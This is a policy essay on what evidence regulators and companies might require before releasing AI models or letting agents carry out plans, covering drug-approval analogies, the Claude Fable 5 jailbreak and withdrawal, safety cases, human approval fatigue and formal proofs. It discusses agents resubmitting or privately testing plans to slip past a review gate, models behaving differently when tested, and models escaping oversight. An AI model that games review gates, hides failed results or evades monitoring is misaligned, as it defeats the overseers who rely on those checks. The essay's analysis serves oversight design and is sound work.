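The simplest remedy is to limit resubmissions, but a limit alone may not deter anyone. If a bad plan has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, three attempts give it a 14 percent chance. That chance is worth about $143 to the operator, and the attempts cost no more than $30. The company would also have to define what counts as a resubmission. If the limit applies to each plan, the agent can change a few details and start again, so limiting attempts per task makes more sense.

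Reviewers can also count every attempt when judging the evidence. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) examines the common worry that researchers will otherwise test many hypotheses "in the hopes of getting lucky", and uses drug approval as its running example. The simplest correction divides the permitted false-pass rate by the number of attempts. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent over 14 attempts, each test would have to allow only about 0.36 percent. This correction is unnecessary if every attempt costs enough to deter a bad applicant, but if one payment covers many attempts, reviewers have to adjust for them.

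With an e-value, the gate can carry an unsuccessful plan's score into the next round. If a plan succeeds in six of its first ten cases, its score is about 0.43, and the next round should start at that score instead of at 1. Otherwise the agent could discard its bad results. It could also discard them by testing in private and submitting only the best run, so the company has to run the tests itself or keep a record that the agent can't alter.

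A deposit can replace the missing cost. Suppose submission is free, approval is worth $1,000, and the operator loses a deposit F whenever a plan fails. Submitting a bad plan is not profitable on average if α × 1,000 ≤ (1 − α) × F, where α is the chance that it passes. If α is 5 percent, a deposit of about $53 is enough. An operator with a good plan that has an 80 percent chance of passing would lose the deposit one time in five, at an average cost of about $11. This seems a fair price for a less demanding test, though a much larger deposit would also discourage honest operators who weren't sure about their plans.

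A reviewer can also threaten to refuse future applications. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and others on a regulator that uses future access to testing to influence which projects an applicant submits. This threat could work well with a developer that expects to release models for years. It will do little to deter an AI agent that the operator can replace with a fresh copy, so any ban has to apply to the operator's account or the company behind it.

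### What an AI system stands to gain

An AI developer, like a drug company, can profit from winning approval. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the developer and the required tests cost $1 million. A developer that knows its model is too dangerous to meet the standard still expects to gain by applying unless the false-pass rate is below 0.1 percent. Making the tests more expensive solely to deter such applicants would waste money and shut out smaller developers. Penalties for releasing a dangerous model would deter the same applicants without raising costs for everyone else.

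The false-pass rate is also much harder to know for a dangerous model than for a useless drug. In a randomised trial, statisticians can calculate how often a placebo will appear to work by chance. There is no similar calculation for how often a dangerous model will pass a safety test, so someone would have to try the test on examples known to be bad. Even if the test caught all of them, it would take about 300 examples to show with 95 percent confidence that the false-pass rate was below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1 percent. A company might be able to collect 300 harmful database plans, but nobody is going to build 3,000 dangerous models to calibrate a test.

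With a plan gate, it is less clear who the applicant is. The agent receives no money when the company approves its plan. But if its developer trained it by rewarding completed tasks without penalizing rejected proposals, it may behave like a firm whose trials are free. In that case C is zero, and the agent has a reason to submit bad plans whenever the test has any chance of passing them. The developer could change this by deducting points for each failed submission during training. If completing a task earns 1 point and a failed submission loses 0.05, submitting a bad plan is not worthwhile when its chance of passing is below about 4.8 percent.

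That calculation describes the incentives during training, but the agent may not respond to them as a profit-seeking firm would. It may have learned a general habit of resubmitting, or learned to stop proposing difficult but useful plans. The company can check by giving the agent tasks with a known bad option and counting how often it submits that option under different penalties. If the agent can't tell which of its plans are bad, a penalty can't make it hold back only the bad ones, and the company has to rely on the test to catch them.

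## What to require before an AI model is released

Drug companies know roughly what they will have to show the FDA, but developers of AI models have no equivalent list of required tests. A regulator can't decide how strict a safety test should be until someone decides what the test should measure.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In an early proposal, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until companies had shown in trials that the algorithms were safe and effective. *Safe before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, applied the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to prove safety at several approval gates. The AI Now Institute, a New York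 research group critical of the big AI companies, studied the FDA in 2024 and thought the most useful lesson was how drug law gets companies to produce information.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed procedure based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than some large amount of computing power would first apply for permission, giving a timetable, security measures and an estimate of what the model will be able to do. During training, the regulator would write requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a card stating how the developer may deploy it.

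All four proposals rely on evidence that developers would have to produce. People also use "FDA for AI" to describe schemes that don't, such as licensing developers based on their qualifications or having the government test finished models itself.

*Certified Safe* names five main challenges for its plan. Two of them together make up the demand for evidence: writing a list of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready for release, and devising a reliable experiment for each requirement.

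### Whether AI models meet the conditions for approval

Drug approval works partly because of facts about drugs and the companies that make them. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell described those facts and asked which also held for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Some of the answers have changed since.

A regulator needs a clearly defined product to review. Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, but companies keep changing AI models after training them. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) or connecting a model to new tools can change what it will do, so earlier test results may no longer apply. A single model can also become two products. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the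 public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

An approval would have to cover a model together with its safeguards and permitted users, much as a drug is approved for the use stated on its label. That could work while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because other people can then remove the safeguards.

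*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. This avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one, and it suits rules on security or record-keeping. But a regulator that requires test results before approval still has to specify which model the results must cover.

The firms at the frontier are easy to identify. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House in September. Carpenter and Ezell worried that cheaper training methods would let many smaller organisations build dangerous models, and that companies deploying a model might lack the expertise or access to test it properly. Their first worry looks reasonable. Anthropic checked whether other models could find a set of software flaws that Fable 5 had found, and Kimi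 K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one that could. An American approval rule could cover all six signatories and still leave similar abilities freely available.

Outsiders also have difficulty seeing what AI developers are doing. A drug company registers its trials and needs hospitals, doctors and patients to run them, whereas an AI developer can train and test a model in its own data centre without telling anyone. The largest training runs use so much computing power that a cloud provider could notice them, but an unfavourable safety test leaves little evidence outside the company. For comparison with another regulated industry, Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

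This is slowly improving. The six signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). In September the advocacy group ARI and dozens of other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models (ARI, 2026).

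The last condition is that the regulator can enforce its decisions. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for all its customers that night. No drug regulator could get a drug out of people's homes that quickly. But the government has no comparable way to disable weights that people have already downloaded, or models from abroad.

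Carpenter and Ezell think that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs because harm from AI could spread across borders. The history of drug law is mildly encouraging. European countries long had weaker rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard instead of setting off a race to the bottom.

### Harms that nobody can count

Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objection is that tests may miss catastrophic harms from AI. Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can measure it and roughly predict how it will affect a patient. A trial gives a drug to many people and counts these harms. A catastrophic harm from AI may be too rare to appear in any test, may never have happened before, or may be something nobody has thought of.

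Testing before release can miss dangerous results simply because they are rare. If testers hold 100,000 conversations with a model and see no dangerous result, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A model that has 100 million conversations a day could still produce nearly 3,000 dangerous results daily at a rate just under that limit.

Drug trials have the same weakness. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 22 percent chance of missing a side effect that strikes one patient in 2,000. But such a drug injures people one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it once they notice. An AI system that helped someone release a dangerous virus might do most of its damage the first time this happened.

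The calculation also holds only if the test conversations resemble those after release. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, and once one finds such an input, thousands of others can copy it. A test on typical users is therefore a poor measure of the risk from attackers, however many users it includes.

Unprecedented harms have no past frequency from which to estimate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between harms that people can list but can't assign probabilities to and harms that nobody has imagined. Their example is the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. The people running those tests had plenty of data and knew that prices could fall.

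The best reply is that developers can measure what a model can do before it does any harm. An AI model can't help an amateur attack a power grid unless it can find and exploit software flaws, and testers can measure that ability thousands of times on isolated computers. This resembles using a surrogate endpoint for a drug, and carries the same risk of measuring the wrong thing. The test results are most convincing when the model fails. If skilled testers have plenty of time, good tools and a version of the model that never refuses, and still can't get it to carry out any step of an attack, the public probably can't either.

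Developers can largely no longer rely on a model being too weak at hacking to do serious harm. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A developer with such a model has to show that its safeguards work, and testers can still check this by repeatedly attacking them.

The objection is stronger for a model that pursues aims its developer never intended. Nobody knows which situations would bring this out, and the model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. A regulator could require the developer to put a number on the risk, but that number would come mostly from the developer's assumptions. Limits on what the model may do and who may use it would probably protect better against this kind of harm than a numerical pass mark.

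Carpenter and Ezell think that regulators may overcome these obstacles by experimenting. Drug approval took most of a century to develop and drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Governments could start with reporting rules, learn which tests predict trouble, and add a veto later. They admit that this could go badly wrong if the worst harms occur while regulators are still learning. They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a terrible outcome, without considering how people would respond to the rule.

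### Danger before release

A dangerous AI model can do harm before it goes on sale, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and does little harm. Thieves may steal the model's weights, employees may use it for work the developer has not thought through, or it may escape a test environment. The September letter to the Senate cites recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes.

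Drug law requires a company to notify the FDA before it first gives a new compound to a person, which happens before the company seeks approval to sell the drug. An "FDA for AI" that examined models only before public release would leave out this earlier check. *Certified Safe* starts its process before training for this reason, and the first challenge it lists is that a developer may deploy a model without permission, for example inside the company.

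Before training, there is no model to test, but a regulator could ask for a forecast of the model's abilities, proof that the data centre is secure, and a promise to pause training to test partly trained versions. Once training ends, the developer can run nearly all the tests it would need for release. Running them before internal use would add little cost, since the developer has to run them anyway, and would cover a period when employees may be giving the model access to valuable systems.

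### What evidence a developer can supply

Capability evaluations are the cheapest kind of evidence to produce. Testers give the model tasks such as breaking into a practice network and record how many it completes. The regulator has to specify how hard the testers must try, since a model may fail only because it refused or lacked a tool that an attacker would have. The regulator also has to say what score would change the release decision, or the developer can report a high score and release the model anyway.

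In red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that teams from the company, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This shows that such a technique was hard to find, but one may still exist, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find one. A regulator could ask how many hours the attackers spent, how skilled they were and what access they had, so that it could compare results across models.

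Controlled studies of beginners come closest to a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare how well they do. In a study that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about making a biological weapon. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but chance could explain both differences.

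AI models that score well on biology exams may give beginners less practical help in the laboratory than the scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had just the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

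So few people succeeded, however, that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If 6 percent of beginners can complete a task unaided, researchers need about 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model doubles the rate. Such trials are also slow. This one ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. A regulator could reserve laboratory trials for models that do much better than their predecessors on quicker tests.

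A safety case organizes such evidence into an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer states a claim, divides it into steps, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's published account of Fable 5 contains the material for a safety case. The claim might be that releasing Fable 5 to the public does not give attackers hacking help they couldn't already get.

| Step in the argument | Evidence that Anthropic reported | What would undermine it |
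|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't unlock the model's hacking abilities in general | Thousands of hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak | A technique that works for many kinds of attack |
| A narrow jailbreak exposes little of value | Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, also block many requests that are probably harmless | A narrow jailbreak that yields help weaker models can't give |
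| Anthropic will notice and stop attacks that get through | The company monitors use and keeps customer data for 30 days | An attack that monitoring misses or finds too late |

The last column lets everyone see in advance what would change the decision. Laying out the argument also shows where there is little evidence. For the third step, Anthropic described its monitoring but did not say how often the monitoring catches an attack or how long that takes. A regulator could ask the company to have testers stage realistic attacks without warning the monitoring team, then report what share were caught and how long it took to catch them.

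A well-organised argument can still be wrong, and the developer chooses which steps to include. A safety case for Vioxx could have presented sound evidence on pain and stomach bleeding without mentioning heart risks. The regulator therefore needs to require developers to address certain claims, and to let outsiders propose others.

### What governments require in December 2026

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is much weaker than the FDA-style approval a White House adviser had described in May. It tells agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not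 authorise mandatory licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for many automated tests but not for a laboratory trial that takes a summer.

Under this order, the government does the testing, and only for hacking. A developer does not have to investigate whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape the developer's control. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control of when to release their models. Ten days after the order, the government showed with Fable that this was not entirely true.

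European law requires more of developers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. They do not need the office's approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies and restrict or withdraw models.

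California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. The California law relies on publicity and fines. A developer has to follow its own framework but largely decides how demanding that framework is.

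Congress is considering three stronger bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's Amodei published another plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

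| Rule or proposal | Who must produce evidence | To what stated standard | Who sees it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nobody; the government tests models that developers volunteer | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Government agencies | Officially, nothing |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models | Criteria that the developer writes, covering four required risks | The EU's AI Office | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
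| California law | Large developers | The developer's own published framework | The public, in summary, and state officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York law, from 2027 | Large developers | The developer's own published framework | The public, in summary, and state officials | Fines |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers, with independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standard | The verifiers and a new regulator | The government could block a dangerous model |
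| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers, with independent verifiers | Evaluations that a new regulator would set up | The verifiers and the regulator | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies run tests | Safety standards that the government sets | The government | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Amodei's plan | Developers, with outside testers | Risk assessments that the law would require | Outside evaluators, some of them inside the companies | The government could block risky training |

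None of the rules already in force is full approval regulation. The state laws require developers to report on risk but don't make release depend on the findings. EU law comes closer, but the Commission would normally step in after a model is on sale. Only the MONITOR Act would clearly make every covered developer wait for permission. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models earlier, before companies used them internally.

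Government evaluators can choose tests that a developer would avoid, but they know the model less well than the developer does, and there will never be many of them. The SAFE AI Act would be stronger if developers also had to submit their own evidence for the evaluators to challenge. The Act would also be slow to take effect, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

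Companies are also trying to shape the outcome. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September want the government, not companies, to set the standards.

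### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

If a regulator doesn't publish a standard, applicants can't know what evidence to produce. The Fable episode is a test case for that argument, because Anthropic had produced a lot of evidence and the government stopped the model anyway.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said officials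 had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Anthropic said the flaws were minor. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of them. Spencer Fane, a law firm, notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June.

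The government gives a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does these evaluations, and that other departments don't have to review this kind of order as they would an ordinary export licence. When lifting the controls, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. This implies that something had changed, and the new classifier is the obvious explanation. The government has not published either evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found a danger that Anthropic missed.

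The Cato Institute called the result a licensing system in disguise, and worse than a formal one. Cato considers FDA-style approval too slow and too open to political pressure, but it points out that a regulator acting under a statute would have to give reasons and allow an appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process based on technical facts. Both have an interest, since Cato opposes most regulation and Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales, but their complaint about the missing standard doesn't depend on whether Fable was dangerous.

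The episode supports a narrower version of the argument about published standards. Anthropic tested its model extensively without a published standard, partly to protect its reputation and partly to keep its own safety promises. But it couldn't know whether its tests covered what officials cared about. Before release, it looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, and the government acted on a narrow one. Once Anthropic knew about the complaint, it needed less than three weeks to compare Fable with other models and build a fix. It could have made the comparison before release if a rule had required it.

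A written standard would also have narrowed the dispute and let developers know whether their models passed. Under the safety case above, a narrow jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers help that weaker models can't. On Anthropic's evidence, this one didn't, so Fable could have stayed on sale while the company fixed the problem. Under a rule against any jailbreak, Fable would have failed, but so would every other model, as Anthropic argued at the time.

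Other developers learned little from the case about what to test. According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions mentioned promises by Anthropic to detect security risks and cooperate with the government. The next company can't learn from such promises how secure its model must be. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That may persuade them to hand over their models early, but they still won't know what to test.

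Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out worse motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some to suspect the government was singling the company out. It recommends that the Commerce Department say publicly what the threat is, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might have the same problem.

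Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could turn this into a standard by stating which scores would delay a release and which would justify a recall. The regulator should be wary of letting the companies choose those scores.

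### Publishing the standard while keeping some tests secret

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not made it public by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted at that time that outsiders did not even know which models the framework covered.

There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could show attackers which methods work and which systems are weak. Developers might also train a model on the test questions, either deliberately or by accident if the questions are online. The model would then score well on a safety test, or badly on a test of dangerous skills, without being any safer. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because publishing a trial's design doesn't change how the drug acts in the body.

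These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the standard. A driving examiner can publish the rules of the road without announcing the route of each test. An AI regulator could likewise publish the abilities it measures, the help and time that testers give the model, the score that triggers further safeguards, and what those safeguards must withstand. It could keep the current questions secret and release old ones for practice. It would also need to limit how often a developer can take the secret test, because each attempt reveals something about the questions.

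Publishing the standard in advance should also encourage research, as it does in Henry and Ottaviani's model. An AI developer that doesn't know the threshold, or learns it only after training, has less reason to spend months on safeguards.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres that already handle classified work and take no money from AI developers. These centres could check whether the test measures what it should while keeping the questions secret.

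The executive order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the largest companies may learn where the threshold lies. A smaller developer without contacts among those officials would still have to guess, and so would an academic who might know how to build a better test.

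## What to require before an AI system carries out a plan

A release review covers one model that millions of people may then use, but a single AI agent may submit dozens of plans a day for review, such as a change to a database or an email to every customer. A person usually reads each request before the agent can proceed.

### What happens when a person reads the request

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure how many dangerous commands users approve, someone has to plant some among the requests.

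Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The reviewer in the database migration example needed to catch about 46 percent of harmful plans to be worth having.

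Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session also fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

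The automated checker, an AI classifier that reads each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Having a person review what the checker let through would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The danger of these commands was clear from their text, which is the easiest case for any reader. Even a careful reader cannot tell from a command's text that it corrupts a few old records stored in an unusual format.

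People seem to look harder at whole plans. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. But many of those who do may just want a different design, so the figure doesn't show what share of harmful plans users catch.

Large companies had similar trouble with changes that people wrote. Many of them send each software change to a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team, read a description of the change and decide whether to approve it. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarises a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes. The boards approved over 90 percent of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019.

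The best-known research on these boards comes from DORA, a programme that surveys thousands of technology workers about how their organisations build software. DORA asks who approves changes, how long they take to reach users, how often they cause failures and how quickly the team recovers, then looks for correlations between the answers. Kosli, a company that sells an alternative to approval boards, quotes the main result from the 2018 book *Accelerate*. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, but the share of their changes that failed was no lower. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says that approval by a senior manager also hurts performance.

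These are correlations between what people reported about their own workplaces. A bank with fragile old software may have set up a board because its changes are risky, and if its failure rate is only average, the board could be helping. A failure rate also counts a five-minute fault the same as a ruined database. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, drawing on the consultancy's own research, reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with failure rates or with how reliably systems stayed up, but that effective change management in general had a strong correlation with reliability. The evidence counts against having outsiders read descriptions of every change, but other kinds of checking may still work well.

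### Seven kinds of evidence

An approver can ask for more than a description of the plan. For example, an AI agent at an online shop might propose to merge 12,000 pairs of accounts opened by the same customers, combining their order histories and loyalty points. If it merges two strangers' accounts by mistake, each can see the other's address and purchases. Separating the accounts later takes a lot of work because both customers will have placed new orders.

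The table lists what the shop could require, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it costs | What the approver must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | What the agent says it will do, and why | Almost nothing | Enough to spot a flaw without help |
| Stated predictions | Over many plans, how far to trust the agent's forecasts | Little, but someone must check the outcomes later | Which outcomes matter |
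| Dry run | Every change the plan would make directly | Some computing, and a few hours to check a sample | What a wrong change looks like |
| Rehearsal on a copy | What the changes do to the rest of the system | Building the copy and keeping it up to date | What a damaged system looks like |
| Tests that the planner did not write | Whether things that other people rely on still work | A lot at first, then little for each plan | What the tests leave out |
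| Independent repeat | Whether another planner reaches the same answer | About as much as the original plan | How to settle disagreements |
| Machine-checked proof | That a stated property holds in every case covered | A lot for a single plan, though the price is falling | Whether it is the right property |

The agent might write in its rationale that it matched accounts by surname, phone number and address. An approver who knows the customers may realise that parents and adult children often share all three, but a less experienced one would learn little. A rationale is still useful because it commits the agent to a purpose, which the approver can compare with the rest of the evidence. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the automated checker caught the mismatch.

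Predictions are more useful if the shop scores them. The agent might give a 95 percent chance that fewer than 20 customers will complain within 30 days. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 80 percent of an agent's predictions come true, it will average 0.16 by saying "80 percent" each time and about 0.18 by saying "95 percent", so overstating its confidence worsens its score.

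Building such a record takes time. If 6 out of 30 predictions made with 95 percent confidence turn out wrong, the agent is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated agent would get at least 6 wrong only about once in 300 times. The approver also has to choose the questions, or the agent can fill its record with safe predictions about unimportant things.

In a dry run, the agent's script works out all its changes without saving them. The shop then has a list of the 12,000 pairs of records the script would merge, and anyone who can tell whether two records belong to the same person can check it. At a minute per pair, checking 300 chosen at random takes five hours. If none is wrong, the shop can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the pairs are wrong, which still allows for almost 120 bad merges. The test is also fairly strict, because a list with only one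 wrong pair in a thousand would fail it about 26 percent of the time.

A dry run doesn't show how other systems will react. Merging two accounts might trigger an automatic email to the older address, which a former partner may still read. A rehearsal on a copy of the system would reveal this safely if the copy includes the mail system but can't send real messages. It also lets the shop practise undoing the merge. But copies take work to maintain, and they hold the same private data as the original. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about sandboxes, closed environments in which an agent can do no harm, because someone has to configure them for each new capability.

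The shop's finance team may already have a test that adds up everyone's loyalty points, and the privacy team may have one that checks for orders under the wrong name. These tests are valuable because the people who wrote them weren't thinking about this plan and had no reason to make it look good. The approver can see that a test has failed without understanding the script, but also needs some idea of what nobody has tested.

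In an independent repeat, a second AI system gets the customer data and the task but not the first system's list, and the shop merges only the pairs that both systems find. Suppose 2 percent of the first list, or 240 pairs, are wrong. If the second system would make each of those mistakes only 2 percent of the time, about five wrong pairs would still be merged. If it shares half of the mistakes, because both systems treat a family as one person, about 120 would be. A model from another developer is therefore a better choice than a second copy of the first model. Even so, the two models may share more mistakes than one would hope, given how often the testers and the classifier missed the same commands.

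### Proof-carrying code and the 123 libraries

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a way to run a stranger's program without having to trust the stranger or the program. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may access only the memory set aside for it. The stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what must be true for it to obey the policy, and a small piece of software checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If someone has tampered with the program so that it no longer obeys the policy, the check fails.

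In Necula's proof-carrying code, the applicant submits a program along with a proof that it meets the reviewer's safety rules. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is quick and mechanical. This is the purest example of requiring evidence from an applicant, because the applicant does all the hard work and the reviewer doesn't need to understand how the product works.

For a long time, few people used formal verification for ordinary software because writing the proofs took experts years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. It doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

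In October 2026 that prediction largely came true for one kind of property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see if it crashes.

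Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover 239 of these. They establish that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing can't come close to checking every input, because an input of just eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

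OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Nobody will read them or need to. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

The project's software turned the existing fuzz tests into formal statements automatically, so Claude did not choose what to prove. This matters because a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. The statements are narrow. They assume a simplified model of a particular processor and of the Linux operating system, and they do not cover whether the library gives the right answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules about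 how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The agent's script for merging accounts could be proven never to crash and still merge the accounts of thousands of unrelated people.

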